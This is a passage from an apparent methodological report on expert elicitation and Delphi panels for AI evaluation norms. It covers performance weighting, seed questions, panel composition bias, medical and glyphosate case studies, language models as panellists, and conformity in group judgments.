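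The 2017 paper by Colson and Cooke covers 33 newer studies, which had better funding and documentation than the early ones. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in all but one study. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over every such split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

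A win here means a higher product of calibration and information. On new questions, the performance-weighted answers had about twice the information of the equal-weighted ones, but only about 75% of their calibration score. Performance weighting produced much narrower ranges that were somewhat less reliable. An engineer who needs a usable estimate may like that trade, but an institute that wants to know how bad an AI model's effects could plausibly be may prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting, since overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake there.

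The result could also depend on who does the scoring, since Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the paper. Calleo checked the method in simulations with a different measure of error. In each run, eight simulated experts, some of them biased or overconfident, answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Classical weights without a cutoff had 16 to 19% less error than equal weights. The usual optimised cutoff dropped most of the panel and removed nearly all of this benefit, leaving the error between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Cooke mentions that the practitioner Willy Aspinall prefers a cutoff low enough to keep every expert, and that this "has worked well in practice", although it does not fit the theory behind the scores.

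Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question. Cooke answered that rewarding individual forecasts and building an accurate combined distribution are different goals. In his example, two forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, and the other probabilities match in the same way. For the second, it never rains when the stated chance is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster scores higher on a common scoring rule for individual forecasts (0.835 against 0.665), while the first does better on a calibration test. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella would want the second. Because measures of accuracy can rank forecasters differently, organisers should choose one that fits the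 decision.

### Estimates of AI risk

Regulators want to know how much harm a model could cause, which benchmark scores don't show directly. The non-profit SaferAI has used IDEA to turn scores into estimates of harm. In a pilot that Murray and colleagues published in March 2025, cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. The experts were told to assume that the probability was 25% without a model. The organisers described the model's ability by naming the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. They used five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours.

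The experts thought that the models of the time raised the probability to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. These figures come from very few people, since only seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question and the organisers dropped two people's answers because they had misunderstood the question. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

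The organisers had also divided the experts into two discussion groups, which came to different conclusions. These are the estimates for the second-hardest task:

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that hacking challenges are too tidy to reveal much about real malware development. The five final estimates average 48%, but nobody on the panel gave an estimate close to that. Murray and colleagues suggest that the biggest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter in the real world. A trial with real people might resolve that uncertainty, while more hacking benchmarks would not.

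*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Estimating all ten factors at five levels of AI capability would have required 50 estimates per person in each round, so the team left out steps that attackers nearly always complete.

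The team gave every expert equal weight in the final calculation. It also looked for a substitute for seed questions by checking whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as an expert aware of being an outlier perhaps should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This shows that the experts expressed uncertainty very differently, but not who was right, because the whole group could be far from the truth. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI help was a third of the estimate without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

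For the other eight risk models, the team used five simulated experts, each a copy of a language model told to assume a different professional background. In the ransomware case, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk they implied could be less than a tenth of what the humans expected. Two of the nine risk models show AI reducing the risk. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' narrow, symmetrical ranges, which left out the rare, very costly attacks that pull an average up. It advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

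Other AI projects borrow parts of the method. MIT's Delphi study of AI risks, reported in full in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked its panel for probability distributions of how severe each harm would be over five years, so that the panel's calibration could be checked against later events. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels made up entirely of language models, using seed questions to decide how far to trust each one. The weights helped most when some models were unreliable, while a simple majority vote did about as well when all were strong. The same may well be true of human panels.

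### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that forecasts questions that will mostly have clear answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The researchers found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people, both of which would be hidden if a report gave only the median.

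For some questions, each expert gives three quantiles, as in the classical model, but at 25%, 50% and 75%. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The survey's background information, which may have affected these answers, gave the current share as 2%, but a later version of the same study put it at about 4%.

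Once the results are known, researchers can score such answers much as the classical model scores seed questions. Over many questions, the true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 25% value about a quarter of the time, so a single result can't show whether an expert is well calibrated.

The results should also help show which experts are more accurate, because their forecasts differ widely. The most optimistic quarter predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for more than half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the most doubtful quarter predicted less than 10%. But most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, which is too late for an institute setting a norm in 2026.

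Weighting experts by their track record in another field is easier than testing them on AI questions, but it may mislead. Most of the superforecasters earned their title on questions about geopolitics. Where they differed from the AI experts, they generally expected less progress, so giving them extra weight would lower the panel's forecasts of progress, whether or not that is right. Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 risk specialists did not settle whether superforecasters can usefully judge technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

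### Good seed questions for AI evaluation

An expert's performance on a good seed question should predict their performance on the real question. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes a test of this by Cooke and Goossens, in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than students on technical questions. Questions from an almanac would not have distinguished the two groups as well. The seed questions for a panel on uplift studies should therefore concern people using AI.

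Unpublished trial results would be the closest match. Before Hong and colleagues released the virus trial's results, an institute could have asked its panel what percentage of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If an expert had answered 10%, 30% and 60% for the three quantiles, the true figure of 5.2% would have fallen below their lowest value. The trial's 22 monitored steps could have supplied many more questions.

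But those questions would not be 22 separate tests. If the participants were clumsier than everyone expected, success rates would be lower than expected on most steps, and that one surprise would make a well-calibrated expert look bad on all of them. Calleo shows that the usual formula then treats too many good experts as poor ones. In the worst of the simulations, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when about 5% should have. In three real studies whose seed questions covered the same few quantities in different regions and years, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones, though this estimate depends on how the correlation between questions is modeled. Each additional question of the same kind helps less, and if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

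Benchmark results make it much easier to test experts' accuracy. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts by hiding one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking for an estimate based on the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, the estimates from two leading models of 2025 were off by about 5 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates were little better than noise. Organisers could put the same questions to human experts, as long as they chose results the experts hadn't seen.

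The test also found two problems that matter for norms. The simulated experts' best guesses were accurate, but their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. And on one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents they had been shown. Panels on AI safety mostly have to judge models more capable than any yet tested, so some seed questions should ask about models stronger than those the experts have seen. For example, organisers could show experts only results from before a certain date and ask about a much stronger model released later.

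Evaluators can also make their own seed questions, which a volcanologist cannot easily do. Suppose a panel has to recommend how many rewordings of each prompt a benchmark should include. The organisers could run several benchmarks with different wordings, keep the results private, and ask each expert to estimate how many points the scores moved. Using different models, subjects and question formats would reduce the chance that one surprise affects all the answers. Because the field is small, the organisers would have to check that no panellist had worked on the tests.

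Records of past attacks are a less suitable source for cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, and that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals use AI more routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to find out how much AI adds.

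### Estimating a risk and accepting it

With good seed questions, a panel could tell a developer a lot about what a proposed action threshold would lead to. Suppose the weighted panel gives a 30% chance that a new model makes beginners at least 1.5 times as successful at dangerous laboratory work. Safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is higher than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

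Two developers can agree that the probability of danger is 30% and still disagree about whether to add safeguards. A developer that thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at any probability above 10%, so it adds them. A developer that thinks the two are equally bad should act only above 50%, so it does not.

The panel can estimate some of these consequences, such as how many research projects the safeguards would delay or how many people an outbreak would infect, but it can't measure how many delayed projects are as bad as one infection. Organisers could still ask experts for that number and use the formula to calculate a weighted average of their answers. But no seed question could test those answers, so success at predicting benchmark scores is no reason to give one expert's answer more weight than another's here.

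## How the choice of panellists changes the result

Two panels can use the same procedure and consensus threshold but produce different norms. Suppose 90% of laboratory scientists and 50% of benchmark designers think developers should run a laboratory trial before releasing a model that is good at biology. A panel of 20 scientists and 10 designers would back this rule by 23 votes to 7 (77%). A panel of 10 scientists and 20 designers would back it by 19 to 11 (63%). With a 75% threshold, only the panel with more scientists would adopt it.

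Panel composition bias is a shift in the result caused by the kinds of people the organisers chose. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, consider it more harmful in a Delphi study than in an ordinary survey, because a survey only describes opinions while a panel's answer becomes a recommendation. Organisers rarely choose panellists at random and usually rely on nominations, deliberate selection or professional networks. People with similar training and surroundings can easily agree.

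Groups of experts can differ in knowledge, in values and in what they stand to gain or lose. A scientist who has watched beginners ruin cell cultures may know that a high score on written questions is a poor guide to laboratory work. Organisers can test this kind of knowledge with seed questions and give more weight to people who have it. But accuracy tests can't settle disagreements about values. Two people can predict a trial's result equally well and still disagree about the rule, because one cares more about preventing an outbreak and the other about avoiding delays to medical research.

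A personal stake can distort even a panellist's factual estimates. A developer's employee may lose a bonus if the release slips, while a laboratory scientist may hope to be paid for running the trial. Seed questions, which test experts on known results, cannot remove this effect and may not reveal it. Nobody gains from slanting an answer about a trial that has already finished, so an expert could do well on the test and still slant the estimate that affects their income.

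### Doctors rating their own procedures

The best evidence comes from medicine, where different kinds of doctors have rated the same treatments on the same nine-point scale. In 1990 and 1991 RAND ran two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One combined medical doctors with chiropractors, who practise manipulation, and the other had only chiropractors. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) reports that both panels called manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate for the situations they rated. But the chiropractors' panel called it appropriate more often than the mixed panel did.

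With only one panel of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance. Shekelle and colleagues found considerable disagreement even among panels chosen in the same way. But other studies found differences in the same direction. Leape and colleagues (1992), in *Group judgments of appropriateness*, found that an all-surgeon panel rated an operation to clear the arteries in the neck more favourably than a mixed panel did. Kahan and colleagues (1996) compared members of the same panels across several procedures and found that doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it more highly than the other panellists did.

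The gap between specialties can be modest. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, examined a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The vascular surgeons gave an average rating of 5.1 and the other doctors 4.5, both in the "uncertain" third of the scale. That difference would matter mainly for patients near a boundary, where it could move the panel's median from 6 to 7 and change the rating from "uncertain" to "appropriate".

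*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006), which looked at consensus groups in medicine, covered 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who performed a procedure tended to emphasise its appropriateness. People whose own work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other people were. The review found no clear pattern by country and little general evidence about any characteristic other than specialty.

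Both findings have counterparts in AI evaluation. Developers may be too critical of demanding tests because the norms will apply to their models, while independent evaluators may be too keen on them because they would be paid to run them. A panel with equal numbers of each might not cancel out these tendencies, because one could be stronger than the other.

It is hard to tell whether doctors who favour their own procedures are better informed or have more to gain. In an American survey about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures gave higher ratings than those who did not, a difference that a lack of training in cardiology can't explain. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee and so have a reason to limit it, gave lower ratings than other doctors. Incentives could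 explain this pattern, but doctors may also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, or grow confident in a procedure because they have often seen it work.

Discussion doesn't reliably close the gap in ratings between doctors who provide a treatment and the other panellists. In most studies that tracked ratings between rounds, the gap stayed about the same or shrank.

### Which panel is closer to the evidence?

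Knowing that two panels differ does not tell an organiser which one to trust. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a paper on how guideline groups should work, reports consistent evidence that a group's composition influences its recommendations. It also reports that less research had gone into this social side of guidelines than into their literature reviews.

*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of how the World Health Organization (WHO) should form its panels, notes that the case for mixing disciplines rests largely on logic. For example, members' biases may balance out in a mixed group. But the chiropractors may have favoured manipulation more because they understood it better. If so, adding other doctors made the panel's answer worse.

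*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in England in which the groups' ratings could be compared with published research. Its 16 groups contained 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals. Some groups had only general practitioners and others were mixed. The groups rated antidepressants and three psychological therapies for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. The organisers gave only some of the groups a literature review. They also told some groups to assume realistic health-care resources and others to assume ideal ones.

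The groups agreed with the research evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios. Groups of general practitioners agreed with it more often than mixed groups did, even though the usual advice is to mix specialties. Groups with a literature review also agreed with it more often, while the assumption about resources made no difference. Groups were more likely to agree with the evidence when it matched what clinicians already believed.

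Hutchings and Raine still prefer mixed groups because such groups can consider a wider range of opinions. That is a good reason when the aim is to find objections or represent different interests. If the aim is a result that matches the evidence, the English experiment suggests that organisers should at least give everyone a good summary of that evidence, which is also much easier than finding the ideal mix.

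### Reputation and accuracy

Organisers often look for well-known experts. In Boulkedid and colleagues' review of health-care Delphi studies, 63 reports gave the criteria for choosing panellists. Renown was a criterion in 43% of them, membership of an organisation in 35%, a recommendation in 16% and years of experience in 13%. None of these criteria tests whether a person's judgments are accurate.

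Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, examined whether reputation is a good substitute for such a test. They asked experts in ecology and related fields to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings poorly predicted who did. Burgman and colleagues recommend broadly defined groups of experts, structured questions and feedback.

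Reputation may still reflect abilities that these questions don't measure, such as skill at designing a study. So the result is mainly evidence against using fame to choose people who will estimate quantities. The head of a famous AI laboratory may be no better than a little-known laboratory technician at predicting how many beginners will manage to grow cells.

### Glyphosate

In a harder case, from environmental assessment, panels of qualified scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in many weedkillers, causes cancer. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Several regulatory assessments then reached the opposite conclusion.

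| Body | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Probably |
| European Food Safety Authority, 2015 | Is glyphosate itself a cancer hazard to humans? | Unlikely |
| Joint UN and WHO meeting on pesticide residues, 2016 | Does glyphosate in the diet pose a cancer risk? | Unlikely |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2017 draft | Is glyphosate likely to cause cancer in humans? | Not likely |

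The difference in questions can explain the verdict on diet, because a chemical could cause cancer in heavily exposed farm workers and still be harmless in the traces found in food. The difference explains less of the conflict between IARC and the European authority, since both were judging a hazard. Their questions still differed, though, because IARC also considered commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients.

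The bodies also used different evidence. IARC uses publicly available studies, while the regulators also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. Charles Benbrook, who had served as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, compared the evidence on genetic damage in 2019. He found that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by companies, 99% of which found no damage. IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found damage. Companies have a reason to want studies that find no damage, but journals may also prefer to publish studies that find it, so these percentages don't show which set was more reliable.

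Isolating the effect of the panellists requires holding the question and evidence fixed. The EPA came close to doing this in December 2016, when it asked a panel of outside scientists to review its draft assessment. The panellists had the same documents and classification rules, but some accepted "not likely" while others thought the evidence suggested a potential to cause cancer. A different selection of scientists could therefore have changed the panel's advice. This split was still narrower than the one between the agencies, because "suggestive" evidence is weaker than the EPA's "likely" category, which is closer to IARC's verdict.

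Nobody gave the IARC panel the regulators' question and documents, or gave the regulators IARC's, so we can't say exactly how much each cause contributed. The differences in question and evidence would probably have produced much of the conflict with any competent panel. Choices of method also mattered. IARC's experts gave weight to tumours that became more common in mice as the dose rose, whereas regulators gave more weight to comparisons of each dose with untreated animals and to tumour rates in past experiments.

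Panels on AI could split for the same reasons. One panel might use only published trials to judge whether a model can help anybody make a virus. Another might also use developers' internal tests, and judge whether the model raises the risk from typical users. Replacing members of either panel would not remove those differences. To learn how much its choice of experts matters, an institute should give a second panel the same question and documents.

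### Who ends up on an AI panel

A recent medical panel shows how the choice of whom to invite can determine some answers in advance. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) set out to standardise tests of robots that help remove clots from blocked brain arteries in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy Navigation*. The organisers invited to the Delphi panel all 21 experts who had attended an April 2024 meeting on AI-informed robotics for this procedure.

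Twenty people accepted the invitation to join the panel, and two more joined on recommendation. The one who declined represented a charity and felt the specialist exercise was beyond their technical capability, though the charity contributed to the final statement. Panellists could claim more than one kind of expertise. Fourteen were academic researchers, seven clinicians, five data scientists or engineers, three industry representatives, two patient representatives and one a statistician. Eighteen of the 22 were from Europe and the other four from North America.

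All 22 attendees endorsed robotic treatment with AI assistance in the broadest sense, and 19 supported fully autonomous robots. Nineteen also expected robots to make navigation through the arteries safer. Yet Robertshaw and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no high-level evidence that AI navigation is as good as manual navigation. People who attend a meeting about AI robots are probably more hopeful about them than other stroke specialists. The attendees had already concluded that the field needed standard tests, so their later unanimous agreement added very little.

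The threshold for consensus was 80%. Adding two opponents to the panel would have reduced support for autonomous robots from 19 of 22 (86%) to 19 of 24 (79%). It would have taken six to bring the unanimous endorsement of AI assistance below 80%.

Selecting enthusiasts matters less for the panel's main task. Engineers and doctors who work on these robots are well placed to judge whether an artificial artery should bend or have a pulse. The panel also called for research on whether measurements in artificial arteries correspond to complications in living bodies, which would provide a way to check its choice of tests.

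Other AI panels have lost potential members in different ways. The Evals-Consensus project invited newsletter readers to nominate themselves, which favours people who already care about evaluation. In the study of AI and ransomware, most of the experts approached did not take part. Those who decline may be busier or more sceptical than those who accept, and Nasa and colleagues raise the same concern about people who drop out between rounds. Organisers can help readers judge whether this skewed the panel by publishing how many people of each kind they invited, how many refused and, where possible, why.

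### Language models as panellists

Language models are easy to recruit and never drop out, so some researchers have tried them as panellists. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to small panels of people. They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus exercises on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. It fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions, although the paper's discussion section reports 84% of 32.

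The researchers, who did the work at Google, told Gemini to use only public evidence from before each exercise. But Gemini may have learned the published conclusions in training, and an instruction can't remove that knowledge. The same facilitator prepared the questions, prompted the model and analysed its answers.

Comparing Gemini with six newly recruited sleep specialists is more informative. Gemini sided with the majority on 19 of 20 questions. The exception was a newer class of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed because of short-term results, while the specialists worried about long-term data and limits on prescribing. The specialists also argued from experience and practicality, which Gemini never did. Such arguments are much of what a laboratory scientist would contribute to a panel about uplift studies.

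In a later study on strength training, Gemini disagreed with six senior experts on only four of 159 topics. Eight less experienced practitioners gave ratings in the same direction as the senior experts only 65% of the time. Speed and Metwally concluded that including less experienced practitioners risked distorting the result. But they had no data on whose advice made athletes stronger, and Burgman and colleagues' findings are a reason not to assume that the senior experts were right. Gemini may have agreed with the senior experts because both had learned from the same literature, in which case giving Gemini a vote would count that literature twice.

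Khan and Prithula (2025), in *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, used a panel of language models instead of people. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 to rate, from 5 to 10, how much each of six items deserves protection when governments regulate AI in education. After seeing one another's anonymous scores and reasons, the models ended up within half a point of each other on every item. Of the six items, people scored 10, truthful knowledge 9.5 and institutions 5.67.

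According to the published scores, the models nearly agreed from the start. But one model's first-round scores seem to be in the wrong rows. Its explanations don't match the items beside them, and its later notes describe changes from scores that differ from the published ones. The notes imply that it first gave institutions a 7, not the recorded 5, and ranked society above truthful knowledge. If so, after seeing the others' answers it changed two of its six scores by two points and two more by a point and a half.

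Khan and Prithula did not compare the models with people. They recommend the method for early exploration, followed by human validation. No accuracy test could show that 9.5 is the right weight for truthful knowledge. The models' agreement may reveal something about their training, but it is not evidence of what pupils, parents or teachers want.

Panels of models also contain fewer separate opinions than their size suggests. Suppose five independent experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Their majority will be right about 84% of the time. Five copies of a model that always give the same answer will be right 70% of the time, no more often than one copy. For numerical estimates with equally large errors, the equivalent number of independent opinions is:

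n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of panellists and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, five panellists are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only about two. Asking each copy of a model to play a different profession may change its reasoning, but organisers would have to check whether it makes the errors less correlated. Models from different companies may be less similar, though they learn from much of the same text. The formula also applies to people who trained together and read the same papers.

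In *AI Delphi*, Tremblay and Harricharan (2026) used four models to judge ten models' summaries of a Canadian drug assessment. They excluded scores in which a judge favoured itself. But two of the judges were Claude models, so each could still have favoured the other if the exclusion covered only a judge's own work. The judges agreed immediately in 30.8% of cases, and only after receiving information from one another in 61.1%. A human expert decided the remaining 8.1%.

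Models have had difficulty judging AI safety work. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The experts' labels may contain mistakes, but these results give organisers little reason to let models vote on which safety tests to fund.

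### Quotas, separate results, lotteries and public members

Some organisers set quotas. *A minimum data set*, a consensus study on what researchers should measure in a disease of the spinal cord, required that at least one in five panellists have lived experience and that no more than half be spinal surgeons. At least half had to come from outside the steering committee, although the committee still approved every panellist. Quotas stop one profession from dominating a panel unnoticed, but the organisers have to choose the proportions. In the earlier example, equal numbers of laboratory scientists and benchmark designers would give the trial rule 70% support, and it would fail. Someone who preferred a two-to-one ratio could argue that the quota had decided the result.

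A panel doesn't need a perfect ratio of groups if each group's ratings are published separately. Herrin and colleagues' study shows that a mixed panel's summary rating can conceal a split between specialties. Evals-Consensus also scored its four groups separately. Readers who saw that 90% of the scientists and 50% of the designers supported a laboratory trial could ask why. Seed questions would help answer that. If the scientists predicted trial results much better than the designers, knowledge might explain the split. If both groups predicted equally well, differences in values or stakes would be a more likely explanation. The groups need to be reasonably large, because percentages from three or four people mean little.

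Random selection prevents organisers from picking people whose answers they can guess, but it works only as well as the list they draw from. Shekelle and colleagues drew their panels from experts nominated by specialist societies, so the societies still influenced who could be chosen. A good list is easier to make in AI evaluation because the field is small. If only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation, as *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, an institute could list most of them and draw lots. Refusals would still be a problem, and chance could still skew the panel. If 70% of the field supported a rule, support on a random panel of 30 could easily range from 54% to 86%, even if everyone invited accepted.

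For norms that depend on values, the relevant population includes the people who bear the risk. Medical panels seldom include them. Boulkedid and colleagues found 40 studies with several kinds of stakeholder on the panel, and only eight of those included patients. Telling experts what the public wants is not enough either. When one panel on spinal manipulation received information about average patient preferences and costs, its ratings hardly changed.

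When a few members of the public join a technical panel, they may defer to the experts. *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives* (2022) found that patients were more likely to change their answers in mixed panels, while professionals were more likely to do so among other professionals. The patients may have learned something from the professionals or deferred to them. Organisers could reduce the risk of deference by having each group rate the items separately before they meet.

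The charity representative who declined to join the thrombectomy panel would probably have found questions about acceptable risk easier to answer than questions about artificial arteries. An institute setting a threshold for AI safeguards could divide these two kinds of question between two groups. Experts whose accuracy has been tested would estimate the probability that a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, and how many research projects the safeguards would delay. A panel of randomly chosen members of the public would see those estimates and decide whether the developer must act at a probability of 10% or can wait until it reaches 50%.

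## Agreement that comes too early

Even a well-chosen panel can show premature convergence, which is agreement that rises for reasons other than better evidence or argument. In most of the exercises described in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), the experts' answers were widely spread at first and drew closer together in every later round. The experts may have learned from one another, but they may also have given in to the majority, or those who disagreed may have stopped replying.

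Researchers can distinguish premature agreement from learning by checking whether opinions moved toward the better-supported answer or only toward the majority. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call a change for the better "virtuous opinion change". Suppose 14 of 20 panellists predict that at least 20% of the AI group in the virus trial will complete the core tasks, and the other six predict less than 10%. After feedback, four of the six join the majority. Agreement has risen from 70% to 90%, but the true figure was 5.2%, so those four moved away from the truth. If the true figure had been 25%, the same movement would have looked like learning. Cases in which the majority starts out wrong are therefore the most informative.

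In a forecasting experiment by Bolger and colleagues, group size affected how likely people were to change their opinions, but not how much the changes improved their forecasts. Counting how many people change their minds is therefore not enough to show whether their judgments improved.

A guideline panel usually has no correct answer to check its ratings against, but its organisers can ask people why they changed their ratings. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) reports the reasons people gave in three medical Delphi surveys. The most common were that they had had time to reflect (482 responses) and that they had considered somebody else's point of view (424), usually after seeing other people's scores. People may not notice, or admit, that they followed a majority, so these answers don't establish that they changed their ratings because they learned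 something. Random assignment gives better evidence. If organisers show different feedback to two randomly chosen halves of a panel and the final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the feedback caused the difference.

### Following the majority

Some researchers have tested this by giving panels false feedback. Cyphert and Gant (1971), in *The Delphi Technique*, asked people to rate goals for a school of education. They told panellists that the group had rated a low-scoring goal highly, and panellists then rated it well above average. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, falsified the feedback on one goal in a transport-planning exercise, and the ratings moved toward the false figures. O'Brien reviewed such experiments, found the same pattern, and concluded that organisers could use Delphi to guide opinion as well as to collect it.

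Following the feedback can be reasonable, because if most colleagues value a practice, they may know something about it. But if a panel will converge on a figure that the organisers made up, its convergence can't show that the figure is right. An accidental error in the organisers' spreadsheet could mislead a panel in the same way.

In *Propensity to Change Responses in a Delphi Round*, Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) ran a Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, to study which people change their answers. In the second round, between 51% and 76% of those outside the middle half of the group's answers changed theirs, depending on the type of question and how dogmatic they were on a personality test. Dogmatic people changed significantly more often than the others, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected the opposite. This may be because dogmatic people look to an authority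 for support, and the group's median was the nearest thing to one.

The students changed their answers almost as readily when the question was what American values ought to be. *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments* (Dalkey and Rourke, 1971) likewise found that value judgments converged about as much as factual ones. This conflicts with the evidence Dalkey had mentioned two years earlier that people hardly converge on how they personally feel. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits questions of value as well as fact. But conformity would also produce convergence, and the ratings alone can't rule it out because value questions have no correct answer to move toward.

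The size of the majority shown to panellists also seems to affect how they vote. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which panellists were more likely to move toward the group if the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. When agreement was below the consensus threshold, some seemed to vote against the group on purpose. Organisers who tell panellists how close an item is to passing may therefore invite tactical votes.

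Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* that people moved toward the majority opinion, though those with more expertise changed less. When Bolger and colleagues (2011) had panellists forecast the results of Australian football matches, the majority's view influenced changes of mind more than written reasons did. Showing how confident each person is may not counter this, because confidence may reflect status more than expertise, as Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process*.

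Following others can make a group's average answer better or worse. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime five times each. Students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group. Their answers often ended up in such a narrow range that the truth lay near its edge or outside it.

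Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more hopeful result with 1,360 people online. They put most participants in networks of 40. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate, because people with good first estimates changed their answers less and drew the others toward those answers. When one person was connected to everybody, the average moved toward that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad.

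As in the equal networks, those of Dalkey's students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate. A Delphi panel resembles an equal network as long as everyone sees the same median. But an organiser who quotes a famous panellist's reasons at length gives that person much more influence. The benefit also depends on the accurate people being the stubborn ones. On a panel about AI evaluation, the most stubborn members may be those who have spent years on a particular method.

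### Whose ratings panellists see

Organisers can change which items pass by choosing whose ratings to show. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three projects about surgery. Two projects chose outcomes for research to measure, and the third chose information to give patients before an operation. Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 to 9. For the second round, half saw only their own group's ratings, and half saw both groups' ratings separately. Each group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3.

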